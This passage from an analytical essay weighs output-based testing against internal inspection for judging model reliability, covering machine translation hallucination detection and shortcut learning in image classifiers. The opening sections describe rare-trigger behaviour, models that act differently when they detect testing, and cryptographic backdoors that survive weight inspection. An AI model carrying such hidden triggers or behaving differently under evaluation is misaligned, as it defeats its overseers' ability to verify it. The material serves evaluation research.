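samples are enough to estimate the risk in use to within r, with a probability of at most η of missing by more. The trigger's rarity in testing, ε, does not appear in the formula.

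Most of this evaluator's advantage comes from being allowed to sample inputs from actual use, which the evaluators who see only outputs may not do. The comparison therefore favours internal evidence less than it seems to. Suppose we want an estimate within 0.05 with 95% probability. With γ = 0.8, the formula requires about 62,000 samples from use and as many from testing. Scoring the model's outputs on a random sample of about 740 inputs from use would give the same precision, by the same statistical inequality that Srivastava uses.

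The theorem also seems to have a gap. In it, the evaluator learns how harmful the triggered behaviour is from the test inputs, but if only one input in a million sets off the trigger, a sample of 62,000 will probably include none that do. The theorem does not establish that internal access alone solves the problem, though a probe could still help find suspicious inputs for people to examine.

### Models that cannot be told apart

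Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a formal version of the underdetermination argument in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. If two models behave identically in every situation an evaluation can include, we cannot tell them apart, even with unlimited data from that evaluation. This holds whether or not the models detect the test. Statisticians say that the property on which the models differ is not identifiable.

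He illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half the layouts the agent meets in deployment. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another relies on the guardrails and falls in when they are missing. A third deliberately takes a dangerous shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails. All three can pass the tests, so the result applies to ordinary fragility as well as scheming.

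The theorem is nearly true by definition, since it assumes that two such models exist. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility. It is useful for showing which kind of extra evidence would help. Testing on a few layouts without guardrails could distinguish the agents, while another thousand layouts with guardrails would add no evidence.

He also derives a more encouraging bound. Let I be the information a model receives about whether it is being tested, measured in natural units, where certainty corresponds to about 0.69. The probability of any behaviour can differ between testing and use by at most √(2I). If I is 0.005, the difference is at most 0.1. Evaluators who make their tests closely resemble real use can therefore limit how much any model's behaviour could change, without knowing its weights. Measuring I is hard, because a model may notice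 signs that its evaluators have overlooked.

### Backdoors that survive inspection

In Srivastava's cryptographic example, an inspector who could read the function out of the weights could use it to make a trigger. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that access to the weights is not always enough to detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that lets whoever planted it change the model's answer by slightly altering the input.

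The first construction works for any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which software uses to prove that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The altered classifier checks its input for a valid signature and changes its answer if it finds one. Without the key, no efficient method of querying the classifier will find even one input on which it differs from the original. But someone reading the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

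The second construction is harder to detect, but it applies to a narrower class of models, those that pass their inputs through a layer of random weights and train only what comes after it. A saboteur follows the normal training procedure with the normal data, but draws the random weights from a distribution that contains a secret pattern, which the saboteur can use to change the model's answers. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even given all the weights and training data.

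Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove this for large language models, whose developers train nearly all the weights. But their result shows that full access to a model does not guarantee that someone can find whatever is hidden in it. The backdoor in the second construction depends on who chose the random numbers, so a buyer who could verify that they came from a trustworthy source would have protection that neither testing nor inspecting the finished model can provide.

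## Machine translation: good averages and rare severe errors

A test record is useful only if someone can tell the right answers from the wrong ones. In translation people usually can, because a person who reads both languages well can compare an output with its source text in a minute or so. They don't have to wait for an outcome, as they would when checking a network's sepsis predictions. Translation is therefore a good case for output-based testing.

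People who use translation software are less able to spot its errors than the people who test it, because they usually can't read one of the two languages. They may not notice a fluent sentence that has nothing to do with the source. Errors this bad are rare, so they barely lower an average score. Suppose one system scores 90 out of 100 on 9,980 sentences and 0 on 20 others that it translates into unrelated text. Its average is 89.82. A system that scored 89.8 on every sentence would rank lower, even though it would be much safer.

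### How testers score a translation

The oldest automatic scores compare a system's output with a reference, a translation that a professional has written in advance. One of them, chrF, measures how many short sequences of characters the two share. It is quick and inexpensive, but it can score a wrong translation above a reasonable one. If the reference is "The meeting is on Monday", the output "The meeting is not on Monday" matches nearly all of it but means the opposite. "They will meet on Monday" matches much less but is a reasonable translation.

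Newer scores come from neural networks. Developers trained one called COMET on human ratings of translations, and a version called COMET-QE reads only the source and the output, with no reference. Testers also increasingly use a large language model as the judge. In each case one network assesses another, and the two may have the same blind spots. Developers can exploit a metric too, by having their system produce several candidate translations and keep the one that the metric rates highest. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that their automatic ranking might favour such systems and that a human evaluation would supersede it. (WMT is an annual conference that runs contests for translation systems and for the metrics that score them.)

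In the most detailed human evaluations, bilingual annotators mark each error, name its type, such as an omission or a wrong term, and grade its severity. These annotations give far more information than a single score, but some of it is lost when testers add up the errors. Under a scheme that deducts 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, a translation with five clumsy word choices loses as many points as one that leaves out a "not".

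A challenge set is a collection of inputs written or chosen to provoke a particular kind of error. WMT (2026) included a contest for such sets for the eighth year running. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists sets on legal terms in different varieties of German, on refusals and invented content, and on gender in translations from Turkish. Turkish has one pronoun for both "he" and "she", so a system that translates a sentence about an engineer into English has to pick one or word the sentence to avoid both. Testers can use a challenge set to count how often the system picks "he". The count can establish that a fault exists, which a random sample might miss, but it doesn't measure the error rate in ordinary use, because the sentences were chosen to be difficult.

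### Changing the input

Metamorphic testing does not need a reference. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, and then checks whether it did. In this pair, only the number changes:

| English source | Correct German translation |
|---|---|
| Take two tablets before breakfast. | Nehmen Sie zwei Tabletten vor dem Frühstück ein. |
| Take three tablets before breakfast. | Nehmen Sie drei Tabletten vor dem Frühstück ein. |

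If a system returned the first German sentence both times, at least one of its translations would be wrong. A program could detect this by checking whether the outputs are identical, so the tester would not need to know German. A stricter test would require "zwei" to become "drei" and everything else to stay the same.

The test checks only whether the two outputs are consistent. If the system wrote *nach dem Frühstück* ("after breakfast") both times, the pair would pass. The strict version also raises false alarms, because a system may correctly rephrase the second sentence. Even changing "two" to "one" also changes the noun, from *Tabletten* to *Tablette*.

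Small changes to a sentence can cause much worse failures than a wrong number. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) studied networks whose output became unrelated to the source sentence after a slight alteration. They traced these failures to unusual training examples that the network had memorised. Noise in the training data could explain similar failures on unaltered sentences. Testing with altered sentences may therefore reveal faults with different causes from those found by sampling unaltered ones.

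### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems and 30 language pairs, and human annotators judged half of the pairs. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) reports that Google's language model Gemini 2.5 won most often, and that dedicated engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below large language models on every task. Localazy (2026), a company that sells translation tools, reports that human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs. The annotators' taste in style may explain part of this result. A place in the top group is also weak evidence of how often a system makes severe errors.

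The 2026 contest for metrics measured how closely automatic scores follow human ones. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its own translation models, gives some of the results next to those for TransRubric, a judge that Tencent built by giving a language model a list of error types to look for:

| Evaluator | Agreement on individual translations | Agreement on whole systems |
|---|---|---|
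| TransRubric, using Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.744 | 0.920 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| COMET22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| COMETKiwi22 (no reference) | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The first column shows how closely the difference a metric finds between two translations of the same text correlates with the difference human annotators find. The second measures agreement about which of two systems is better. chrF only compares characters, but it is nearly as good as GPT-5.6 Sol at choosing between systems. It falls much further behind on individual translations, which are what matter to someone who receives one. Even a correlation of 0.744 accounts for only about 55% of the variation in the human judgements.

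Differences among human annotators account for some of the rest. Tencent had ten professional annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English out of 100, and their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. Scores from ten runs of TransRubric varied by only 3.3 points, but this consistency doesn't show that they are accurate, because TransRubric could make the same mistake in every run. When choosing the better of two translations, TransRubric agreed with an expert standard 60% of the time and the average annotator did so 55% of the time, which suggests that many of the pairs were very close in quality.

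A judge may also favour its own translations. In Tencent's scores for the WMT26 texts, the best result was 92.6, for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in a mode that lets it reason before answering, and the same model was one of the two judges. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B judged instead, DeepSeek's lead over GPT-6.1-Sol shrank from 3.1 points to 1.7, and Qwen3.8-Max scored slightly higher than DeepSeek. The two judges use the scale differently, so these changes are only weak evidence of bias.

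References have also become less independent. WMT (2026) says any references in the 2026 metrics contest are machine translations that people have corrected, or that software has selected and reviewed. This could matter because a judge may prefer text close to the machine's version. The judge described in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked corrected machine translations first and human translations written from scratch in the middle. Its developers could not tell whether it was rewarding polish or penalising human translators' freer choices.

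The choice of texts affects the result even more than the choice of judge. Tencent's previous model, Hy-MT2-30B-A3B, scored 92 on a standard set of sentences translated between English and other languages, but 73 on the WMT26 texts. On 5,000 samples from real use, TransRubric found at least one accuracy problem in 56% of the model's outputs, and omissions or additions in 21%. Many of these problems may have been slight, and Tencent was measuring its own product with its own judge. But a buyer who saw only the score of 92 would not have expected them. Tencent says its new model makes omissions or additions in 74% fewer samples, which would reduce the 21% to about 5.5%.

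Other developers have had to change how they test. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that older neural metrics no longer agree well with human judgement, and describes an earlier WMT test set as mostly "solved" by the best systems.

A yes-or-no answer about a particular sentence would often help users more than an average. Garland (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describes an entry for a part of the 2026 contest in which metrics are used to identify translations with no errors. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* of the European Association for Machine Translation presents a method that combines the judgments of several language models to decide whether a translation is free of major and critical errors.

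### Fluent and unrelated

Translation researchers call a translation a hallucination when it is severely detached from its source. (People who work on chatbots use the word more loosely, for any invented claim.) *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) is the most thorough study of such errors in an ordinary translation network. In one of its examples, a German sentence invites guests to move into their rooms, open the windows, enjoy the view and breathe deeply. The network translated this as "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

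Guerreiro and colleagues trained a network on two-thirds of a collection of 5.8 million German–English sentence pairs, and had it translate about 1.3 million clean sentences from the rest. Nobody could read all the results, so they ran ten detectors over them and took up to 500 of the most suspicious translations from each. Professional translators then annotated the resulting 3,415. They judged 2,048 to be correct and 1,073 to contain lesser errors. The other 294 were hallucinations:

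- 118 were fully detached from the source;
- 90 were strongly but not fully detached;
- 86 repeated words or phrases over and over.

The 294 hallucinations are a minimum, since the translators saw only a small part of the output. Earlier studies had put the hallucination rate between 0.2% and 2%, and Guerreiro and colleagues expected theirs to be near the lower end. At 0.2%, a document of 500 sentences would contain one hallucination on average. By the rule of three, finding no hallucinations in 1,500 random sentences would rule out a rate that high, but bilingual people would have to read every sentence.

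The detectors performed very unevenly. COMET-QE, a respected metric for ordinary errors, missed almost all of the fully detached translations, probably because the training data for such metrics contains few very bad examples. Another detector flagged translations that the network had given for several different sources, much as the tablet test would, but only if their quality scores were also very low. It caught only 10 of the 294 hallucinations, and 18 of the 47 translations it flagged were correct.

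One hallucination detector used internal evidence from the translation network's attention mechanism, which controls how much each part of the source affects the next word. It looked for translations in which almost all the attention went to the marker at the end of the source sentence. Nearly all the translations with this pattern were correct, although researchers had believed, plausibly, that it meant the output was not based on the source. A second measure, based on how many source words received little attention, worked well, but it mostly caught hallucinations that a simpler detector had already found.

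The simpler detector used the network's confidence. A translation network assigns a probability to each word it produces, and this detector averages the logarithms of those probabilities over the sentence. No other detector that worked without a reference translation did better. The researchers classify this average as evidence from inside the model, but the probabilities are outputs, and anyone who can see them can calculate the average without examining the hidden units.

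Guerreiro and colleagues also found a way to repair many of these errors. They took 200 translations that the confidence detector flagged, generated ten alternatives for each while randomly switching off some of the network's units, and used COMET-QE to choose the best. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the share of hallucinations fell by about two thirds. Most hallucinations therefore seem to be chance failures in generating a particular output. The fully detached ones were the hardest to fix, which suggests a more lasting fault.

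### How much of the source reaches the translation

*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) compares internal evidence with evidence from outputs, using the same network and translations for both. The internal detector measures how much the source sentence contributes to the translation. A translation network writes one token at a time, and each token depends partly on the source and partly on the tokens already written. If the source contributes very little, the network may be continuing a plausible English sentence instead of translating a German one.

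ALTI+, a method Ferrando and co-workers published in 2022, calculates the source's contribution from the activations. It rewrites the activations at each layer as a sum of vectors, one for each token that fed into them. The closer a vector is to the total, the larger its share. Suppose the total is (4, 2), of which (3, 2) comes from the source and (1, 0) from the words already written. Ignoring signs, the entries of the total add up to 6. The source vector differs from the total by 1, which gives it a score of 6 − 1 = 5, and the other vector differs by 5, which gives it a score of 6 − 5 = 1. The source's share is 5/(5 + 1), or about 83%.

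The method follows these shares back through all the layers to the original tokens. For each word of the output, Dale and colleagues then add up the shares of all the source tokens. They average these sums over the words to score the translation, and treat a low score as a warning. If a translation has four words with source shares of 83%, 70%, 75% and 60%, its score is 72%.

Their best external detector was LaBSE, a separate network that turns sentences in many languages into vectors. Sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, so the detector measures the angle between the vectors for the source and the translation. It uses nothing from inside the translation network, so it provides output-based evidence about the translator, although LaBSE can make its own mistakes.

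To compare the detectors, we can set each one to catch 90% of the hallucinations and ask what share of its warnings are right:

| Detector | What it uses | Warnings right, all hallucinations | Warnings right, fully detached only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence | Output probabilities | 13.9% | 31.0% |
| Source contribution | Activations | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| COMET-QE | Source and output | 14.2% | 6.0% |
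| LaBSE | Source and output | 25.9% | 70.3% |

The internal measure was more than twice as precise as the network's confidence at detecting fully detached translations, and almost as precise as LaBSE, but it was no better than confidence at detecting hallucinations in general. Dale and colleagues count 323 hallucinations among the 3,415 translations, slightly more than Guerreiro and colleagues do, so if a detector flagged every translation, 9.5% of its flags would be correct. To catch 90% of the hallucinations, the internal measure would have to flag about 2,300 translations, of which 12.5% would be hallucinations. LaBSE would have to flag about 1,100.

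Dale and colleagues suggest that the internal measure does worse on partial hallucinations because it averages over the whole sentence. If a network translates the first half correctly and hallucinates the second, the correct half raises the score and can hide the error. An average over a test set can hide a severe error in the same way.

The detectors look even less accurate in ordinary use. At the setting in the table, LaBSE would wrongly flag about 45 of the roughly 3,300 translations that were not fully detached, a false alarm rate of 1.4%. If the same rate held in a service where one translation in 10,000 was fully detached, only about one warning in 150 would be right. The true figure would probably be better, because other detectors had already flagged the study's translations as suspicious, and most translations are easier to judge.

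LaBSE also did best at choosing replacements for bad translations. In a sample of 200, human annotators judged 20% of the original translations correct, compared with 56% of the replacements chosen with LaBSE from ten alternatives and 49% of those chosen with the internal measure. But the internal measure works for any pair of languages that the translator handles, including pairs for which nobody has trained a good model like LaBSE.

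*Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) describes another detector based on how much each token contributes, and reports that for English–Chinese and German–English it beat detectors built on quality estimation. Beating LaBSE would have been more impressive, because quality estimation had already done badly at this task.

### Whether a detector improves the estimate

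A detector can help people find hallucinations but still leave the total number uncertain. Suppose a detector flags 10,000 of a million translations. People check 1,000 of the flagged ones and find 90 hallucinations, so there are probably about 900 among the 10,000. They also check 1,000 of the unflagged translations and find none. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the other 990,000, or nearly 3,000 more, could still be hallucinations. The estimated hallucination rate for the whole million ranges from about 0.09% to 0.39%.

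If they had checked 2,000 random translations instead, they would have expected to find about two hallucinations, which would give an upper bound of about 0.3%. The detector has given them 90 examples to study but has not lowered the upper bound, and this would be true whether it used activations or outputs. To lower the bound, they would need to know how many hallucinations the detector misses, which again means checking translations it did not flag.

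### Language models as translators

Most of these results on detectors come from one small network of an older type that translated German into English, a pair with plenty of training data. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Large language models now do much of the translation, and they can fail in ways the older networks did not, such as refusing to translate a sentence or answering a question in the text instead of translating it. One WMT26 challenge set covers refusals, added material and hallucinations.

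In a typical language model, the instructions, source text and translation also form one sequence, so a low contribution from the source might mean something different. For example, a model following a glossary in its instructions would properly take some of its wording from the glossary. The figures for the 2022 detectors therefore cannot be assumed to apply to current systems. Belikova and Rykov (2026) find in *Mycelium* that scores for hallucination detectors are hard to compare even between current benchmarks, because the benchmarks define and label hallucinations differently.

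The most accurate evaluators in Tencent's table are language models that read the source and the translation. They don't need access to the translator's activations, so a customer can use them on a commercial service. They may still miss the rarest errors, since COMET-QE also agreed well with human judgement in earlier tests but did poorly on hallucinations.

### Neurons for tense and features shared between languages

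In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) looked for the individual neurons that matter most to a translation network. They reasoned that different networks learn similar properties, so a neuron with close counterparts in other networks is probably important. Translation quality depended on the neurons they found, many of which tracked familiar features of language, such as tense. By changing a single neuron's activation, they could alter a translation predictably, for example from the past tense to the present.

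This is good evidence that some grammatical information is localized, even in a network where much else is distributed. It does not show how often the network gets the tense wrong, because a neuron may control tense in most sentences but have little effect in a long one with several verbs. Measuring the error rate requires counting wrong tenses in a sample of translations. The work gives engineers a possible way to correct errors, but it did not produce a better estimate of reliability.

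Large language models also seem to use some of the same features for different languages. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses largely the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and separate features to produce the answer in the right language. If models do share features this way, a test in one language might be some evidence about how a model performs in another.

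Shared features are only limited evidence that a model that translates some languages well will also translate others well. Tencent trained its earlier model for 38 languages. The model scored 92 when it translated between English and the languages in the main test, but 68 for 64 other languages, most of which had much less training data. After the team trained the model's successor on those languages too, it scored 93 on them. The earlier model may well have used shared features for all these languages, but nobody could have predicted a 24-point gap from those features. The developers found the gap by testing translations in those languages.

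## Image recognition: right answers for the wrong reasons

A network that only has to label a photograph "cancer" or "harmless" can often be right without using the part of the picture a doctor would look at, whereas a network that translates a long sentence correctly has almost certainly used the words in it.

Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a mole they think is cancerous. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on this ink. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cancerous and harmless moles, with ink around 80% of the cancerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. A network that answered "cancer" when there was ink and "harmless" otherwise would be right 85% of the time.

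Engineers usually set aside a random part of their collection before training and score the network on it afterwards. This held-out test shows whether the network has merely memorised its training examples, but it would not expose the problem here, because the held-out photographs have ink on them in the same proportions. The network would score about 85% again, but it would miss every cancer in a clinic where nobody had drawn on the patients yet.

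### Chest X-rays and Covid-19

In 2020 many research groups reported networks that could detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated what such networks had learned. The groups had generally published instructions for training a network and not the network itself, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, so DeGrave and his co-workers trained their own in the same way. They used two datasets:

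| | Covid-negative X-rays | Covid-positive X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 112,120 from one American hospital | 408 from scientific publications and websites |
| Dataset II | 96,270 from one Spanish hospital | 1,596 from several hospitals in the same region |

Dataset I resembles the ones in the published studies. All its positive images come from one source and all its negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering on the images, predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

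The networks had an AUC of about 0.99 on held-out images from the dataset they were trained on. When DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on the other dataset, the AUC fell to 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other. Guessing would score 0.5, so the networks lost about half and about 60% of their advantage over guessing, respectively. The researchers had expected Dataset II to be safer because its images came from a single region, but networks trained on it also did badly on the other dataset.

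The researchers considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better on new hospitals, so the network's size did not explain it. The drop also remained when the researchers counted only the cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19. They checked this because the positive cases in Dataset I might have been easier, since journals tend to print X-rays with clear signs of disease, whereas the labels in Dataset II came from laboratory tests.

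To find out what the networks were using, the researchers made saliency maps, which colour each pixel of an image by its importance to the output. Their method, Expected Gradients, compares the image with Covid-negative images from the training data. For each comparison, it gradually blends one image into the other and measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel along the way. If a pixel is 0.5 brighter than in the comparison image, and raising its brightness by 1 would raise the output by 6 on average over the blend, its importance is 0.5 × 6 = 3. The method then averages each pixel's importance over many comparison images.

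The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to show left and right. They also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't normally use any of these to look for Covid-19.

The researchers also trained a pair of networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also changed the letters and the borders of the image. The Covid-19 classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite label from the originals.

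Finally, the researchers edited X-rays by hand. Swapping the letters between a positive and a negative image raised the classifier's estimate of the probability of Covid-19 in the negative image from about one in a million to about one in two. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only about four had a larger effect. The positive image still scored nearly 99% with the negative image's letters, so the classifier must have used other features as well. In another negative image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners raised the estimate from about one in 76,000 to one in 120.

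### How the shortcuts came to light

Both sides of the argument about output-based testing can cite this case. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use such systems until someone has applied methods for explaining them, and Vandenburgh uses the case to argue that reliability is not enough for trust. But the first sign that the networks had failed was a drop in accuracy on an ordinary test with images from other hospitals.

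The researchers suspected shortcuts before they ran that test. The Allen School (2021), their department at the University of Washington, reports that they became suspicious because of how other groups had assembled the training data. A person can notice that all the positive images came from one place without access to a network.

Most of the later evidence also came from outside the classifiers. The networks that altered X-rays learned from the two groups of images, not from the classifiers' weights. Swapping the letters tested the classifiers' outputs on specially made inputs. DeGrave and colleagues also published the average of all the X-rays from each source, and even these averages show differences in the letters and borders.

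Only the saliency maps used the classifiers' weights, and they are a borderline case of internal evidence. They measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes. Someone without the weights could estimate this by changing each pixel slightly and rerunning the classifier, but for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, that would take about 50,000 runs at each step of the blend. Access to the weights makes the calculation much faster. The researchers then used the maps to choose which edits to try, and the edits showed that the letters affected the answer.

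Testing on data from other hospitals can miss a shortcut that works in all of them. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to predict a patient's sex from an X-ray, and others to predict whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front. These networks had an AUC of about 0.95 or higher on both datasets. If more men than women had Covid-19 in both datasets, a classifier could use sex as a cue and still pass the outside test.

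DeGrave and colleagues infer that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from signs of disease, which goes somewhat beyond what they measured. They showed that a network can learn to recognise sex from an X-ray, but not that their Covid-19 classifiers did. They had better evidence that the classifiers used the patient's position, which affected the classifiers' output and differed between positive and negative images in both datasets.

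A shortcut that works everywhere may not look like a fault. Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts Are Bad Even for AI* quotes DeGrave's example of a system that judges a patient to be elderly and therefore infers that Covid-19 is more likely. He says this shortcut is "not wrong per se", but could lead to a bad diagnosis because nobody expects the system to use it.

For example, a doctor might start with a 10% chance of disease and double the odds because the patient is old, which gives 18%. If the network has also doubled the odds because of age, and the doctor treats its answer as new evidence from the lungs, the estimate rises to 31%. A trial that measured doctors' decisions with and without the network could reveal this double counting, but the network's accuracy alone would not.

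### Equal scores, different networks

The X-ray classifiers failed largely because of how people had assembled the data. D'Amour and colleagues show that chance can also affect what a network learns. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently under other conditions.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices during training. The researchers then gave the copies stress tests, which use specially designed inputs to check for a particular kind of weakness. Most of the tests used distorted ImageNet photographs. Another, ObjectNet, used new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and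 positions.

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Heavy pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

On pixelated images, a copy one standard deviation above the average would score 22.1%, and a copy one standard deviation below would score 17.3%. On ordinary photographs, the same gap would be about 0.2 percentage points. Scores on ordinary photographs were also of little use for predicting which copies would do well on distorted images, since none of the correlations was clearly different from zero.

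The differences between copies are small compared with the 56-point drop they shared. ResNet-50 does badly on images this pixelated whatever the seed, so underspecification explains only a small part of the failure. But copies with similar average scores can still disagree on individual images. On ObjectNet, where the copies' scores were close, two copies typically gave different answers for 51% of the images, compared with about 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

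D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in medicine. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera not used for the training images. The copies' AUC varied more on those images than on the standard test, and the smaller sample does not easily explain the difference. Ten copies of a network for skin conditions also seemed to differ in accuracy on one skin type, but that evidence was weaker, and D'Amour and colleagues call it exploratory.

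They describe several kinds of stress test. Testers can score groups of inputs separately, as with the skin types, or change the conditions, as with the new camera. They can also compare matched inputs that differ in one respect, as DeGrave and colleagues did by swapping the letters on two X-rays.

These experiments support part of the case for examining a network's mechanisms, because they show that ordinary training, with no planted trigger, produces networks that get nearly the same test score but behave differently on other inputs. But D'Amour and colleagues found these differences from outputs alone, and they recommend more testing of the behaviour that matters in use. Developers also need to repeat the stress tests after retraining a network, even if they change only the random seed.

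### Neurons that match concepts

If researchers could list what each unit in a classifier detects, they might find one that detects ink or lettering without having to guess the right test. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for making such a list for image networks.

They started with images in which people had labelled the areas showing about 1,200 visual concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, they found the activation level it exceeded in only 0.5% of positions across all the images. They marked the areas above that level and compared them with the areas people had labelled. To score a unit against a concept, they divided the area where the marked and labelled areas overlapped by the total area that either covered. If a unit's best score was above 0.04, they called it a detector for that concept.

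Suppose a unit's marked areas cover 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 3,000, and the two overlap in 200. Together they cover 3,800 pixels, so the score is 200/3,800, or about 0.05. That is enough for the unit to count as a lamp detector, even though 80% of the area it marks is not lamp and it misses 93% of the lamp pixels. The threshold is low partly because the method allows each unit to mark only a small part of the images. Bau and colleagues say that changing the threshold alters how many detectors they find but not which networks have more of them.

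They also asked people whether the method's labels described the image patches that most strongly activated each unit. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, people accepted 71% of the method's labels for units that other people had found interpretable, compared with 91% of human descriptions. In the first layer, people accepted only 37% of the method's labels.

A unit can match a concept only if the concept is on the list. A unit that responded to the lettering on X-rays would not count as a detector unless somebody had thought to label the lettering. A list of everyday objects could easily leave out the V-shaped contour that Cammarata thinks one neuron in InceptionV1 detects.

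Bau and colleagues used a random rotation to mix the activations of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, as in the earlier example with two neurons. The number of different concepts that had a unit detecting them fell by 80%. But if the next layer undoes the rotation, the original and rotated networks are equally reliable, even though one appears much easier to interpret. Having many recognisable units therefore makes a network easier to study, but doesn't indicate that it makes fewer errors.

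### Removing neurons

A unit can respond to a concept without having much effect on the answer. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how far each unit favoured one class of image and then tested what happened without it. Their selectivity index is

(a − b)/(a + b),

where a is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and b is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

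Morcos and colleagues then removed units one at a time by setting their activations to zero, and recorded how much worse the network did. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network for small colour photographs it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and there was none in later layers. Morcos and colleagues warn that they measured selectivity for whole classes, such as dogs, not for simpler features, such as fur.

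*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), a reply to this study, confirms that removing one unit barely changes a network's overall accuracy, but finds that it can significantly reduce accuracy on some classes. If a network recognises 1,000 equally common classes and removing a unit lowers its accuracy on five of them by 20 percentage points, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 points. Researchers who look only at overall accuracy could conclude that the unit hardly matters, just as testers can miss a severe failure in a small group of patients.

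Morcos and colleagues also found that removing units can help predict test scores. They trained 192 networks with various settings and removed more and more units from each in random order. The networks that kept their accuracy longest tended to do best on held-out images, with a rank correlation of 0.914. This suggests an internal measurement can sometimes replace a test when labelled data are scarce.

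But the held-out images came from the same collection as the training images. A network that relies on ink around moles also does well on them, so there is no reason to expect this measurement to reveal the problem. Morcos and colleagues say they did not study performance on images from a different source.

### Saliency maps of networks that have learned nothing

Saliency maps are easier to use than lists of units, because an inspector can see at once whether the highlighted part of an image makes sense. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. In one check they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, and in another they trained a network on randomly assigned labels. A map that explains how a network reaches its answers should change in both cases.

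Some methods produced much the same maps anyway. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed. A network trained on randomly labelled handwritten digits could do no better than guess, yet many methods still produced sensible-looking maps for an image of a zero. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to edge detection, which traces the outlines in a picture without a trained network. An inspector who saw the outline of a zero might think the network had recognised its shape.

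Other researchers have objected that the results depend on the images. If an image shows a single digit on a blank background, a map has little to highlight except the digit. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a revised check that uses images with several objects or parts of objects. Some methods that had failed the original checks passed this one, including guided backpropagation, which traces the influence of pixels back through the network's layers. Methods that failed the original checks may therefore still be useful on some kinds of image, but their failures show that a plausible map is not evidence of a sound network until someone has tested the method that produced it.

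DeGrave and colleagues could rely on their maps more than most inspectors can, because they changed the highlighted letters and saw the output change. Without those edits, the maps would only have given them reason to suspect that the letters affected the output.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Saliency maps show which part of an image mattered but not why, a limitation that Kästner and Crook pointed out with CLIP and the labelled apple. If a map highlights the lungs, the network may be responding to signs of disease or to a difference in sharpness between images from two hospitals. An inspector who had not thought of sharpness would probably find the map reassuring.

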